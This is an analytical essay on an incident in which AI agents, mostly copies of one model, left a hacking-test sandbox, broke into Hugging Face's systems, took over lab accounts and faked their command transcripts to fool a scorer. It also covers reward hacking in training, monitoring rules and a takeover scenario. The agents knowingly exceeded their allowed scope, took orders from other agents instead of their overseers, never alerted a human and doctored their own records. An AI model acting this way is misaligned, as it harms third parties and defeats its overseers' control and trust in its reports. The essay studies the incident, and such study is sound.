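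OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents work. It also stopped using IM1 and the models derived from it. High-risk tasks must now run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls and no access to the internet, even through another service. In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give agents a way to stop without completing the task, which they lacked in July.

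The change most relevant to June 27 is that staff must now justify continuing after one of the most serious alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. The system pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

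These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its measures, and some of the measures were unfinished when it published them. A safety committee of its parent foundation's board oversees the work, but the METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to assess it. OpenAI also held back its own work by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

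## Did the agents do what they were told, or go beyond it?

OpenAI's mistakes don't settle what its agents did. A company can run a careless test, and the agents in it can still break the rules of the test. Salvaggio's title is a claim about the models, and its truth depends partly on what "rogue" means. People arguing about the word in July and August used it in at least four ways:

- having malice, or an agenda of one's own
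- exceeding one's authority
- escaping the control of whoever is in charge
- pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means

Someone can exceed their authority without meaning harm. Nick Leeson had no wish to harm his employer, Barings Bank, but people still call him a rogue trader because he made unauthorized trades, which brought down the bank in 1995. So showing that the agents had no malice isn't enough to show that they didn't go rogue.

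### The case against the word

Most of the objections came about a month before the detailed reports, when OpenAI was saying that its models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. On July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility, Rich Mogull (2026) argued in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the model hadn't turned on anyone. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote that the model did "precisely what we asked it to do", which was to get the best result it could on a test. He argued that once OpenAI had removed the guardrails, telling the model to solve the test amounted to telling it to steal the answers from another company.

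Two British cybersecurity professors had told reporters much the same by July 25. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, though he added that the model's way out was to cheat. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University said the models hadn't developed an agenda or attacked anyone out of malice. He compared them to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there. In his view, this shows only that its owner underestimated how literally it would pursue the task.

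By July 27 the computer scientist Cal Newport had gone further. Getting around network restrictions and breaking into servers are exactly what these systems are for, he argued, so there was no rogue agent and no surprising new ability, only sloppiness at OpenAI. He cited Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic, and had received a warning that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". (That is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything OpenAI has published, although it concerns training and not the decision to restart the tests.)

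Part of the dispute is only about the word "rogue", since some people who use it agree with these critics about nearly everything else. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless someone explicitly trains them not to. Buckley could have said the same, but the university's headline says that the model "Went Rogue".

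Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, and that breaking into somebody else's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task. If OpenAI had set limits that ruled out such break-ins, the agents didn't simply do what it asked. In July, it was hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had set them.

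### What the instructions said

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI instructed each agent to capture a flag using only the flaw named in its task, and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. So Mogull's phrase is wrong about the written instructions, which did not permit breaking into another company.

The agents also understood this, at least in the sense that they wrote it down. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", added that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that took the attack to be an intended part of the test. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, so there could be exceptions. (Whether such text gives an agent's real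 reasons is a separate dispute.)

A problem with Buckley's comparison is that his dog doesn't know the park is off limits, whereas these agents had a rule against leaving their assigned environment, and some of them repeated the rule while breaking it.

Sometimes a message from another agent was enough to override the rule. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. No agent had the authority to approve anything at Hugging Face, but the first agent seems to have treated approval as necessary and accepted it from the wrong source, which isn't quite the same as ignoring a rule. Wijk and colleagues also note that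 agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some settings. If so, they were doing what other agents told them to do, not what OpenAI had told them.

### The agents that refused

Other agents stopped. One that found the board wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

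Many of the agents' scruples were partial, and some were odd. One agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided that using the key that way would be unethical, but kept investigating with its stolen credentials. Another considered sending a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It would have had to send the email from the hacked program on Modal, so it asked the board first. An agent called 38148C objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system, and the email was never sent. This was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face users' credentials and extracted the first secrets from one of the company's servers.

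No agent is known to have told a person what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no agents that had tried to alert a human and between three and six that had thought about it. The usual reasons for not trying were that reporting wasn't the agent's task or that it saw no way to do it ("We can notify? No user," one wrote), and none of them looked for a way.

Refusals were rare, but they count against Mogull's argument. The agents that declined to attack Hugging Face were the ones obeying OpenAI on this point, whereas they would have been disobeying it if the instruction to solve the test had also been an instruction to attack.

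### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Most of the agents already had the flags and were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI had said they wanted answers and the July critics had assumed the same.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons in the working text of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have several reasons.

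| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts, in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
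| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they say the two reasons were hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of an old attempt to see how the scorer had treated it.

The attack began with a fairly modest goal. On July 9, the agent that had started the message board noticed a dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym. Access required the owner's approval, so the agent asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. An agent found some the next day. Agents then requested access to various private datasets, and the owners approved a few of the requests. One of the agents found a way to extract secrets from a Hugging Face server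 only after that.

By then many agents had no clear idea how breaking in would help. Some thought that part of the scorer, or the programs they were supposed to attack, might be running on Hugging Face's computers. The investigators couldn't work out why the agents thought so. One of the main organizers on the board sent other agents to look for such a connection and seems to have lost interest when they found none.

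This makes it harder to say that the agents were pursuing their assigned goal. If the goal was to exploit a particular flaw, the agents with impossible tasks had mostly given up on it. If the goal was a high score, the attack didn't help them, because the grader they were trying to satisfy existed only in the published version of the test.

"Pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means" still fits better than most descriptions, as long as the goal is simply to pass. But Buckley's word "literally" doesn't fit. We wouldn't say that a student was taking an exam too literally if they already had the answer sheet and broke into the examiner's office to find out how the examiner catches cheats.

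Buckley's main point still holds, though. Nothing published suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, and they harmed it as a side effect of looking for something else.

### Did the agents have an agenda of their own?

Some agents drifted from the tasks OpenAI had given them, which can amount to having an agenda even without malice. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began collecting access, credentials and information for the group.

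Some agents on the board went further and risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others learn about the scorer. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment. The others urged it on, and it gave in, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agent volunteered for this, which it would not have done if it had only wanted to pass its own test. That counts against Mogull's claim that the model "just wanted to pass the test".

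The volunteers' behavior can also be read less dramatically. Many of them thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, then backed out minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own score too high. Helping other agents appears as a motive for only 21 of the 100 in the table.

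The group's aims also came from the test. Venkatesh Rao, in an essay he labels as AI-assisted, distinguishes the freedom to plan, which the agents clearly had, from the invention of an independent final goal, which nobody has shown. That seems right. OpenAI hadn't told the agents to help a group, but the group's goal was to pass ExploitGym.

This conclusion covers only what happened in July. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

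In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, written after the August reports, Newport still rejected the word "rogue" but offered a new explanation. He argued that an agent's original goal gets garbled over thousands of unsupervised steps, like a message in a long game of telephone.

This explains the drift better than his July post did, but it doesn't explain the consistency. Hundreds of agents spent days on one well-defined problem, how to pass a check they had read about in a real paper. They wrongly believed OpenAI used the check, but their plans followed sensibly from that belief.

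### Did OpenAI lose control?

OpenAI lost some kinds of control and kept others. The agents got out of the sandbox, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack until a week after it ended. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, according to OpenAI's technical report.

But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time, so the company could switch them off once it knew. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work that used IM1 or its close relatives. (It found one more version still running, and shut that down on July 29.)

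People disagree about whether this counts as going rogue. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents entered another company's networks without human knowledge or approval. The think tank also points out that the agents didn't copy themselves elsewhere, so their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed with OpenAI.

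Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a stricter standard from Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy. He considers an AI that does what these agents did to be merely misbehaving, and reserves "rogue AI" for one that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

Hammond's distinction matters because an agent running on computers that nobody responsible can reach would be a much harder problem than the one OpenAI had in July. The agents did escape the sandbox, but the word "escaped" is misleading if it suggests that OpenAI couldn't end the runs.

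### The paperclip objection

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *Going rogue* around the end of July that even if Buckley is right that the models never replaced their goal with one of their own, this should comfort nobody. He found little or nothing to object to in the Live Science account of what happened, but he called the "didn't go rogue" framing "deeply misleading" because people will take it to mean there is no need to worry.

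His argument uses a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone builds a machine far more capable than any human and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine starts by running its factory well, then acquires more steel, energy and money to make more paperclips. It stops people from switching it off, because then it couldn't make any. Eventually it takes apart cities, farms and people for raw material, without hating anyone and with its original goal unchanged. Steps such as acquiring resources and preventing shutdown are called instrumental goals, meaning things that are useful for almost any final goal.

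By Buckley's standard, this machine doesn't go rogue either, because it is still pursuing the objective somebody gave it. So a machine could kill everyone without going rogue in Buckley's sense.

Häggström's argument is logically hard to dispute, but it applies to some of the critics more than others. Buckley offered little reassurance, telling Live Science that security professionals should take the models' abilities seriously. Mogull already agreed with Häggström. He called the incident a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the system's behavior differed from what its makers wanted, and he found the mundane explanation more concerning than the science-fiction one. The argument does apply directly to Newport, who told readers outside cybersecurity that there was "not much to personally worry about here". One of his readers raised the paperclip machine in the comments.

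The July agents somewhat resemble the machine. In the table above, 66 of the 100 agents sought infrastructure or credentials in general, which are instrumental goals on a small scale.

In one way, what OpenAI's agents did is more worrying than the paperclip thought experiment. Nobody told the paperclip machine to leave people alone, so a reader can imagine that a better instruction would have prevented the disaster. OpenAI's agents already had an instruction that excluded what they did.

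In other ways the agents' behavior is more reassuring than the thought experiment. Some agents refused, and one talked another out of sending an email. The thought experiment also assumes a machine that nobody can stop, but OpenAI stopped these agents.

Häggström adds that Anthropic had just disclosed three incidents of its own, the earliest in April, in which a model under test got onto the internet and hacked a third party. If he's right to group these with OpenAI's hack, carelessness at one company doesn't fully explain them.

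### What surprised one of the investigators

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the METR and Redwood report with two co-authors, gave her own view in a personal essay the same week. She had begun the investigation with much the same picture as the July critics. She expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She thought the talk of agents leaving notes for each other might be a garbled description of something ordinary, and she assumed the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers.

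She was surprised by the number of agents, their several message boards, their focus on the scorer, and their willingness to risk their own tasks for the others. She was also surprised by how hard many of them had worked to disguise their cheating, though they were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool people.

Cotra concluded that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known reward hack was a single agent editing a test so that its own work would pass. She wrote that, compared with those hacks, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

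After readers asked what she meant, she wrote on August 30 that another jump of the same size might lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. They could bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more of its work to AI, and governments and armies might come to depend on the same models. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by the end of February 2027.

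Cotra has read more of this material than almost anyone outside OpenAI, so her surprise deserves some weight. Her "halfway" estimate is harder to use, because she has no scale to measure it on and is extrapolating from two points. The remaining half also includes most of what would define a takeover, such as hiding from people for months and surviving a shutdown.

She answers that the July agents mostly weren't trying to do those things, and might have managed some of them if they had tried. That's a fair reply, since we learn little about whether an agent can do something when it doesn't try. For the same reason, the July events are weak evidence for either view of the later steps.

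### What Salvaggio could answer

Salvaggio's essay quotes the message ending "We should continue", though it is awkward for his view. He calls it a "text string" and uses it to show that agents changed course once they recognized that a task was impossible. In his view, a sentence about scope is just more output, and doesn't show that anything knew a rule and chose to break it. This interpretation depends on his general account of how models produce text.

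He could give a better reply, based on what OpenAI has reported. The agents' written instructions were to stay within their task, but they had sometimes been rewarded in training for doing the opposite. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no option to set one. It searched its environment until it could take full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to IM1.

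So the agents had in effect received two sets of instructions, and in July many of them followed the set from training. This fits Salvaggio's description of a language model as a pinball machine for words, whose builders have to understand how its levers affect each other. OpenAI says it fixes most of the reward hacks it finds and that these got through. But that explains how OpenAI came to build its machine this way, which is what Salvaggio wants people to talk about.

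He could answer Cotra along the same lines. The behavior that surprised her came from a model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. Every step of her takeover scenario also requires people to do something, such as leaving agents unsupervised or giving them control of the company's work. Cotra would probably agree, since she worries that people will do these things. Häggström's objection barely applies to Salvaggio, who denies that models go rogue but doesn't tell anyone to relax.

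The training evidence explains why the agents went beyond their instructions, but it doesn't show that they stayed within them. If a bank pays bonuses to traders who break its risk limits, we would blame the bank for what follows, but a trader who breaks the limits has still exceeded his authority. Salvaggio's phrase "off leash" describes the restraints that OpenAI removed, but it doesn't account for the rule about using only the intended flaw, which OpenAI had left in place.

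## Were there 1,200 agents, or one model run 1,200 times?

Salvaggio thinks the figure of 1,200 agents misleads people because it sounds like 1,200 separate AI systems, when it was really "one model, run 1,200 times". He was objecting to descriptions such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". If he's right, the organizers, volunteers and objectors on the message board were all one mechanism producing slightly different text, and their cooperation may be less remarkable than it looks.

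### One model or two?

Salvaggio's figure is nearly right. He reports that about 95% of the agents came from IM1, which matches what Wijk and colleagues found for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Among all the agents that used the main message board, the share was about 90%. A text search for traces of the board found 1,074 runs of IM1 and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. This hardly weakens his argument, since the agents were still runs of two models from one company, not 1,200 different systems.

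The runs differed in their tasks and in how long OpenAI let them reason. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so even two runs with the same task soon diverge. Some agents on the board looked for their "exact duplicates", meaning other runs with the same task, and formed teams with them.

### The stochastic flock

Salvaggio was already calling large groups of agents "stochastic flocks" before the attack. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, published on February 22, Salvaggio (2026) extended the description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) to agents that act on each other's output. He compared such a flock to the programs that trade shares at high speed, and his main worry was that errors would build up unseen until something broke.

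In August he also used the term to resist the suggestion of a mind in "swarm" and "hivemind". The objection is fair for "hivemind" but odder for "swarm", because people say that locusts swarm without thinking they share a mind, and his own February article used the phrase "agential swarms".

The metaphor also doesn't reliably prevent readers from imagining a shared mind. In June, in Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock*, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, interpreted it as describing agents that interact without central control, so that the group's behavior emerges from many small decisions based on chance. She was sympathetic to the term but also described what it refers to as "a sort of hive mind".

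Nerlich quotes a Bluesky commenter who saw a deeper problem with calling a group of agents a flock. The commenter asked, "What does the flock know that no parrot could?" A flock of starlings makes shapes that no single bird intends, so anyone who uses the word seems to admit that a group of agents can do things its members can't. Nerlich adds that some systems of agents have orchestrators that direct the work, and that people probably need to watch those as well as the flock.

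### How much do copies repeat each other?

Salvaggio's argument relies on what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. If ten employers each screen job applications in their own way, an applicant whom one wrongly rejects can still get through at another. If all ten use the same screening program, they all wrongly reject the same applicant.

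He connects this to the "artificial hivemind", a name he dislikes. It comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They collected about 26,000 real questions that people had asked chatbots, all with no single right answer. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and had each model answer each question 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Software then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity of each pair of lists, with 1 for identical answers.

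When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of a 0.8 similarity score comes simply from answering the same question. They got almost the same average, 0.805, from 15 mostly newer models. They then looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. Across as many as 50 varied questions, half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.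 Answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity, though, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

Nobody has a good human comparison. People might favor the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers but dropped it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

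They don't deny that the models concentrate on a few ideas. In the original study's data, 90% of the metaphors about time involved a river. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found something similar in fiction, which supports an example Salvaggio uses. They asked four small models for 20,000 stories with almost no instructions. About half contained a lighthouse, over a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88% included at least one of the same 11 words.

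The lighthouses are hard to reconcile with Salvaggio's claim that models converge on whatever their makers have optimized them for. One of the four models has public training data, and Hamilton and Mimno found that fewer than 4% of the stories in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. Presumably no one intended the models to write about lighthouses. A company can know that copies of its model will converge without knowing what they will converge on, which fits the weaker version of Salvaggio's claim that OpenAI should have expected trouble.

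### How much does an extra copy add?

If copies give similar answers, adding more of them brings less than the numbers suggest. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from statistics to estimate how many independent agents a team is really worth:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their answers, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective size is about 10. Adding more agents would never raise it above 10, because the maximum is 1 divided by ρ.

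In their experiments, 30 copies of a small model that discussed a hard multiple-choice test gave answers barely more varied than one copy's. On math problems, 30 copies that only reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about six independent copies, but when they could see each other's answers, they were equivalent to fewer than two.

Two other studies support this. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), increasing a group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas it proposed only from about 3.1 to 3.3. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two different agents performed as well as or better than 16 identical ones.

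All of this supports Salvaggio's remark that extra agents mostly duplicate each other. But these studies mainly measure how varied a group's answers are, or how well the group does when it pools them. The agents in July were instead searching for a way to cheat, and in a search, one agent's success can be enough if it tells the others.

### How a rare event becomes likely

An invented example shows how much the number of runs matters. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board and can't see what the other runs are doing. The chance that a given run doesn't start a board is 0.999. The chance that none of 1,200 runs does is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 0.30, so there is roughly a 70% chance that at least one does.

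A company that tested 100 runs beforehand would have less than a 10% chance of seeing this behavior at all. It could easily conclude that its model doesn't behave this way.

The figure of 1,200 is too low for estimating the chance that some agent would start a board, because it counts the agents that used the board once it existed. Any of the tens of thousands of agents in the test could have started it. With 20,000 runs, at least one board is practically certain. Even if the chance per run were 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one board would still be about 86%. On these assumptions, the board's appearance needs no special explanation. OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents, which presumably raised the chance for every copy.

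The calculation no longer holds once the first note is posted, because later agents can find the message board instead of having to think of it themselves, so the runs are no longer independent. If one run in ten finds the note and replies, 1,200 runs produce about 120 users of the board. Without sharing, they would produce about one agent that starts a board.

The real events followed this pattern fairly closely. At least two agents started boards separately, since the founder of the main board didn't know that another had appeared about five hours earlier. The main board then grew quickly, with 76 agents posting on it within six hours.

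The agents may also have understood each other better because they were copies. The founder's first message, written in capitals and underscores, conveyed little more than that its bug had "no consumer" and that it was seeking an idea. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood such messages immediately, and suggest that this was because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

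### One mistake and one discovery

Salvaggio writes that a company running 1,000 agents may catch an error a single agent would have missed, or may just repeat the same error in all of them; both happened in July.

The agents' lasting mistake was to believe that OpenAI would check how they had captured their flags, and newcomers picked up this belief from the board. It was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its flag, so it couldn't see that the flag had passed and tell the others. More varied models might have made the same mistake, since the ExploitGym paper does describe such a check.

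The agents corrected other mistakes quickly. Some of their sandboxes kept resetting for no obvious reason, and one early theory was that they were short of memory. Other agents reported resets in sandboxes with enough memory, and the theory fell out of favor. When one agent used very little data to predict when the next wave of resets would come, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

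The clearest case of agents building on a discovery was their work on faking their own records. OpenAI kept a transcript of each command an agent ran and its output. Agents that had already seen their flag tried to make the transcript show them capturing it properly.

On the afternoon of July 9, one agent announced that it could insert false text before a command's real output, and it posted code that others could use. Another agent extended the method to fake the signal that shows whether a command succeeded. Early on July 11, a third found a way to hide the real output completely. Hours later, a fourth could make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked output, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

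At least three agents seem to have managed some kind of faking before the agent that announced it. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds later, probably because it had broken its own sandbox. The other two don't seem to have posted ready-made code, and other agents didn't adopt their methods. So the copies did keep coming up with the same trick, as Salvaggio would predict. But his account of agents as duplicates leaves out that the trick improved only after an agent shared it in a form others could reuse, which let each one start where the last had stopped.

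### Who did what on the message board

The agents also divided up the work. About ten hours after the main board appeared, a new agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent decided there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning jobs to other agents by name.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. The share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other organizers had become busier. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 runs the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point taken on work that traced back to the successor. With a sample that small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%,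 though even 15% is a lot for one run.

The successor had the same training as most of the others, so its importance came from its situation. It had a large budget and a predecessor's notes. It had also seen its own flag early. Agents called this being "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to notice. Being poisoned seems to have shaped its instructions to others. More than 15% of the assignments it gave concerned tampering with transcripts, a larger share than on the board as a whole.

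Other agents took on narrower roles. During the attack on Hugging Face, many kept to "lanes", each covering one part of the work. Some became recruiters, whose job was to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

One of these experiments answers the question from Bluesky. An agent could never watch the scorer work, because its own run was over by then. On July 9 an agent proposed leaving behind a "trip-wire", a small program that would send a message to the board when something read the flag file. The first attempts produced false alarms and then a few real signals. The successor later revived the project and appointed agents to run it and find volunteers. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered help to one volunteer, which early on July 11 sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent working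 alone could not have learned this, however long its run lasted, because one agent had to finish and another had to be there afterwards.

The volunteers took risks. At another agent's urging, one agreed to try to force a reset of its own sandbox and said it would report back. It never did, and within minutes others warned against repeating the test. Another volunteer said it would crash the program it was supposed to attack, then tried to put it off for two hours. After a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, it apparently went ahead.

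Not all of this was well organized. The agents used words like HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared equipment. This worked well in one team. When the agent in charge of a file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. Another agent gave its teammates about 40 seconds to veto its plan. Other agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

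Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI summaries they relied on may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the activity was. They also find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The trip-wire result and the faked output are better supported than the general impression of teamwork, because they left specific messages and records.

### Does coordination need a mind?

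Agents can coordinate by leaving traces for one another. Ants find short routes to food by leaving scent trails that other ants follow and strengthen, even though no ant has a map. The folders in Artifactory did a similar job, because the traces one agent left there changed what the next agent did.

The agents' communication was much richer than scent trails, since they named each other, gave reasons and bargained. But they also recruited each other and pressed each other to keep promises, which counts against a hivemind because parts of a single mind wouldn't need to do either. At least one agent that read the board also refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, though such refusals were rare.

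The agents had trouble telling each other apart. On July 13, one posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off something unwanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to show who had written each message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

Salvaggio is right to reject "hivemind", but "flock" isn't much better for this case. A flock has no obvious leader and its members all do roughly the same thing, whereas this group had organizers and specialists. We can't tell from the board whether each agent had anything like a mind, but that is a separate question, because coordination only requires that agents read messages and that the messages affect what they do.

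### So how many agents were there?

The answer depends on the purpose of the count, so shared weights don't settle the question. If OpenAI wants to train the behavior away, it has two models to fix, and each fix would reach every copy of that model. If it wants to stop an attack in progress, it has to find every run. A count of the independent opinions in the group should be much lower than 1,200, for the reasons Bertalanič and Fortuna give.

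Counting runs is also difficult, because resetting a sandbox returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left the messages it had posted since then on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

The board also stayed in use after many of its users had stopped. The agents that stopped early on July 12 included all eleven that the investigators' AI agents had picked out as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, but the others kept using what was already on the board. After July 13 a later set of agents found the same board and began signing their messages too. They could do this because the notes were still in Artifactory, so ending the earlier runs hadn't removed what those agents had worked out.

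## Does text prediction explain what the agents did?

Salvaggio's explanation of the agents' behavior starts with next-token prediction. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produced every note and exploit in July, and that is uncontroversial.

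The next step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Salvaggio, companies use RLVR to favor words that tend to lead to answers a program can check. The resulting model writes "high-entropy" words like "perhaps" and "maybe", which let the text continue in many ways, whereas "nope" or "goodbye" would end it. The longer the model writes, the more likely it is to reach an answer that earns the reward.

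He says the note that started the chain of events contained one of these words: "perhaps answer online?" He gives no source for the quote. The word isn't in the first notes on the May board or the main July board, as OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators quote them. It could have come from an agent's working text.

### The stochastic parrot

Salvaggio's "stochastic flock" extends a metaphor from a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper is about the problems with ever larger language models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from training data too vast for anyone to check. The parrot metaphor appears in a passage on why fluent output misleads people. Readers work out what a writer meant, and out of habit they do the same with a model's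 text. But according to the paper, the model has only learned which pieces of text tend to go together, "without any reference to meaning".

People often take the metaphor to mean that language models can't do anything useful. Salvaggio thinks this is a misreading, and that the paper was about what we can reliably infer from a model's output. He still ended up in an argument with Bender about it earlier in 2026, which he recounts in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*. (It's his version of events, though he quotes her posts at length.)

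Salvaggio wrote on Bluesky that he was "kind of done" with the parrot framing for describing agents, because people often stop listening when they hear it. Bender replied that the hostility to this particular metaphor had something to do with misogyny, and Salvaggio agreed. She also suggested that he was walking away from abuse that was never aimed at him.

A week later she read his February article on flocks and objected to its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing." She asked what he meant by AI, how he was measuring the advance and whom he was arguing with. She also asked what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors had denied. He answered that they generate text, code and images that are sometimes what people asked for and often aren't. He said he was arguing with a writer who had claimed that useful AI proved its critics wrong. He couldn't tell where he and Bender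 disagreed.

Salvaggio's answer makes sense for the July attack. A working exploit does the same damage whether or not the agent using it understands it, so the attack doesn't refute the 2021 paper. By August he was using the metaphor for agents again, describing a flock as "many, many stochastic parrots".

The metaphor fits agents less well than it fit the models of 2021, because companies now train models on more than other people's text.

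### How RLVR works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, describe RLVR as a way to train models on tasks with a well-defined measure of success, such as coding and math. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, set out a common version of it. (They work mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba and are not the team that built ExploitGym.) It goes roughly like this:

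1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A program checks each answer and scores it 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts become less likely.
4. The loop starts again with another task.

The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

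advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

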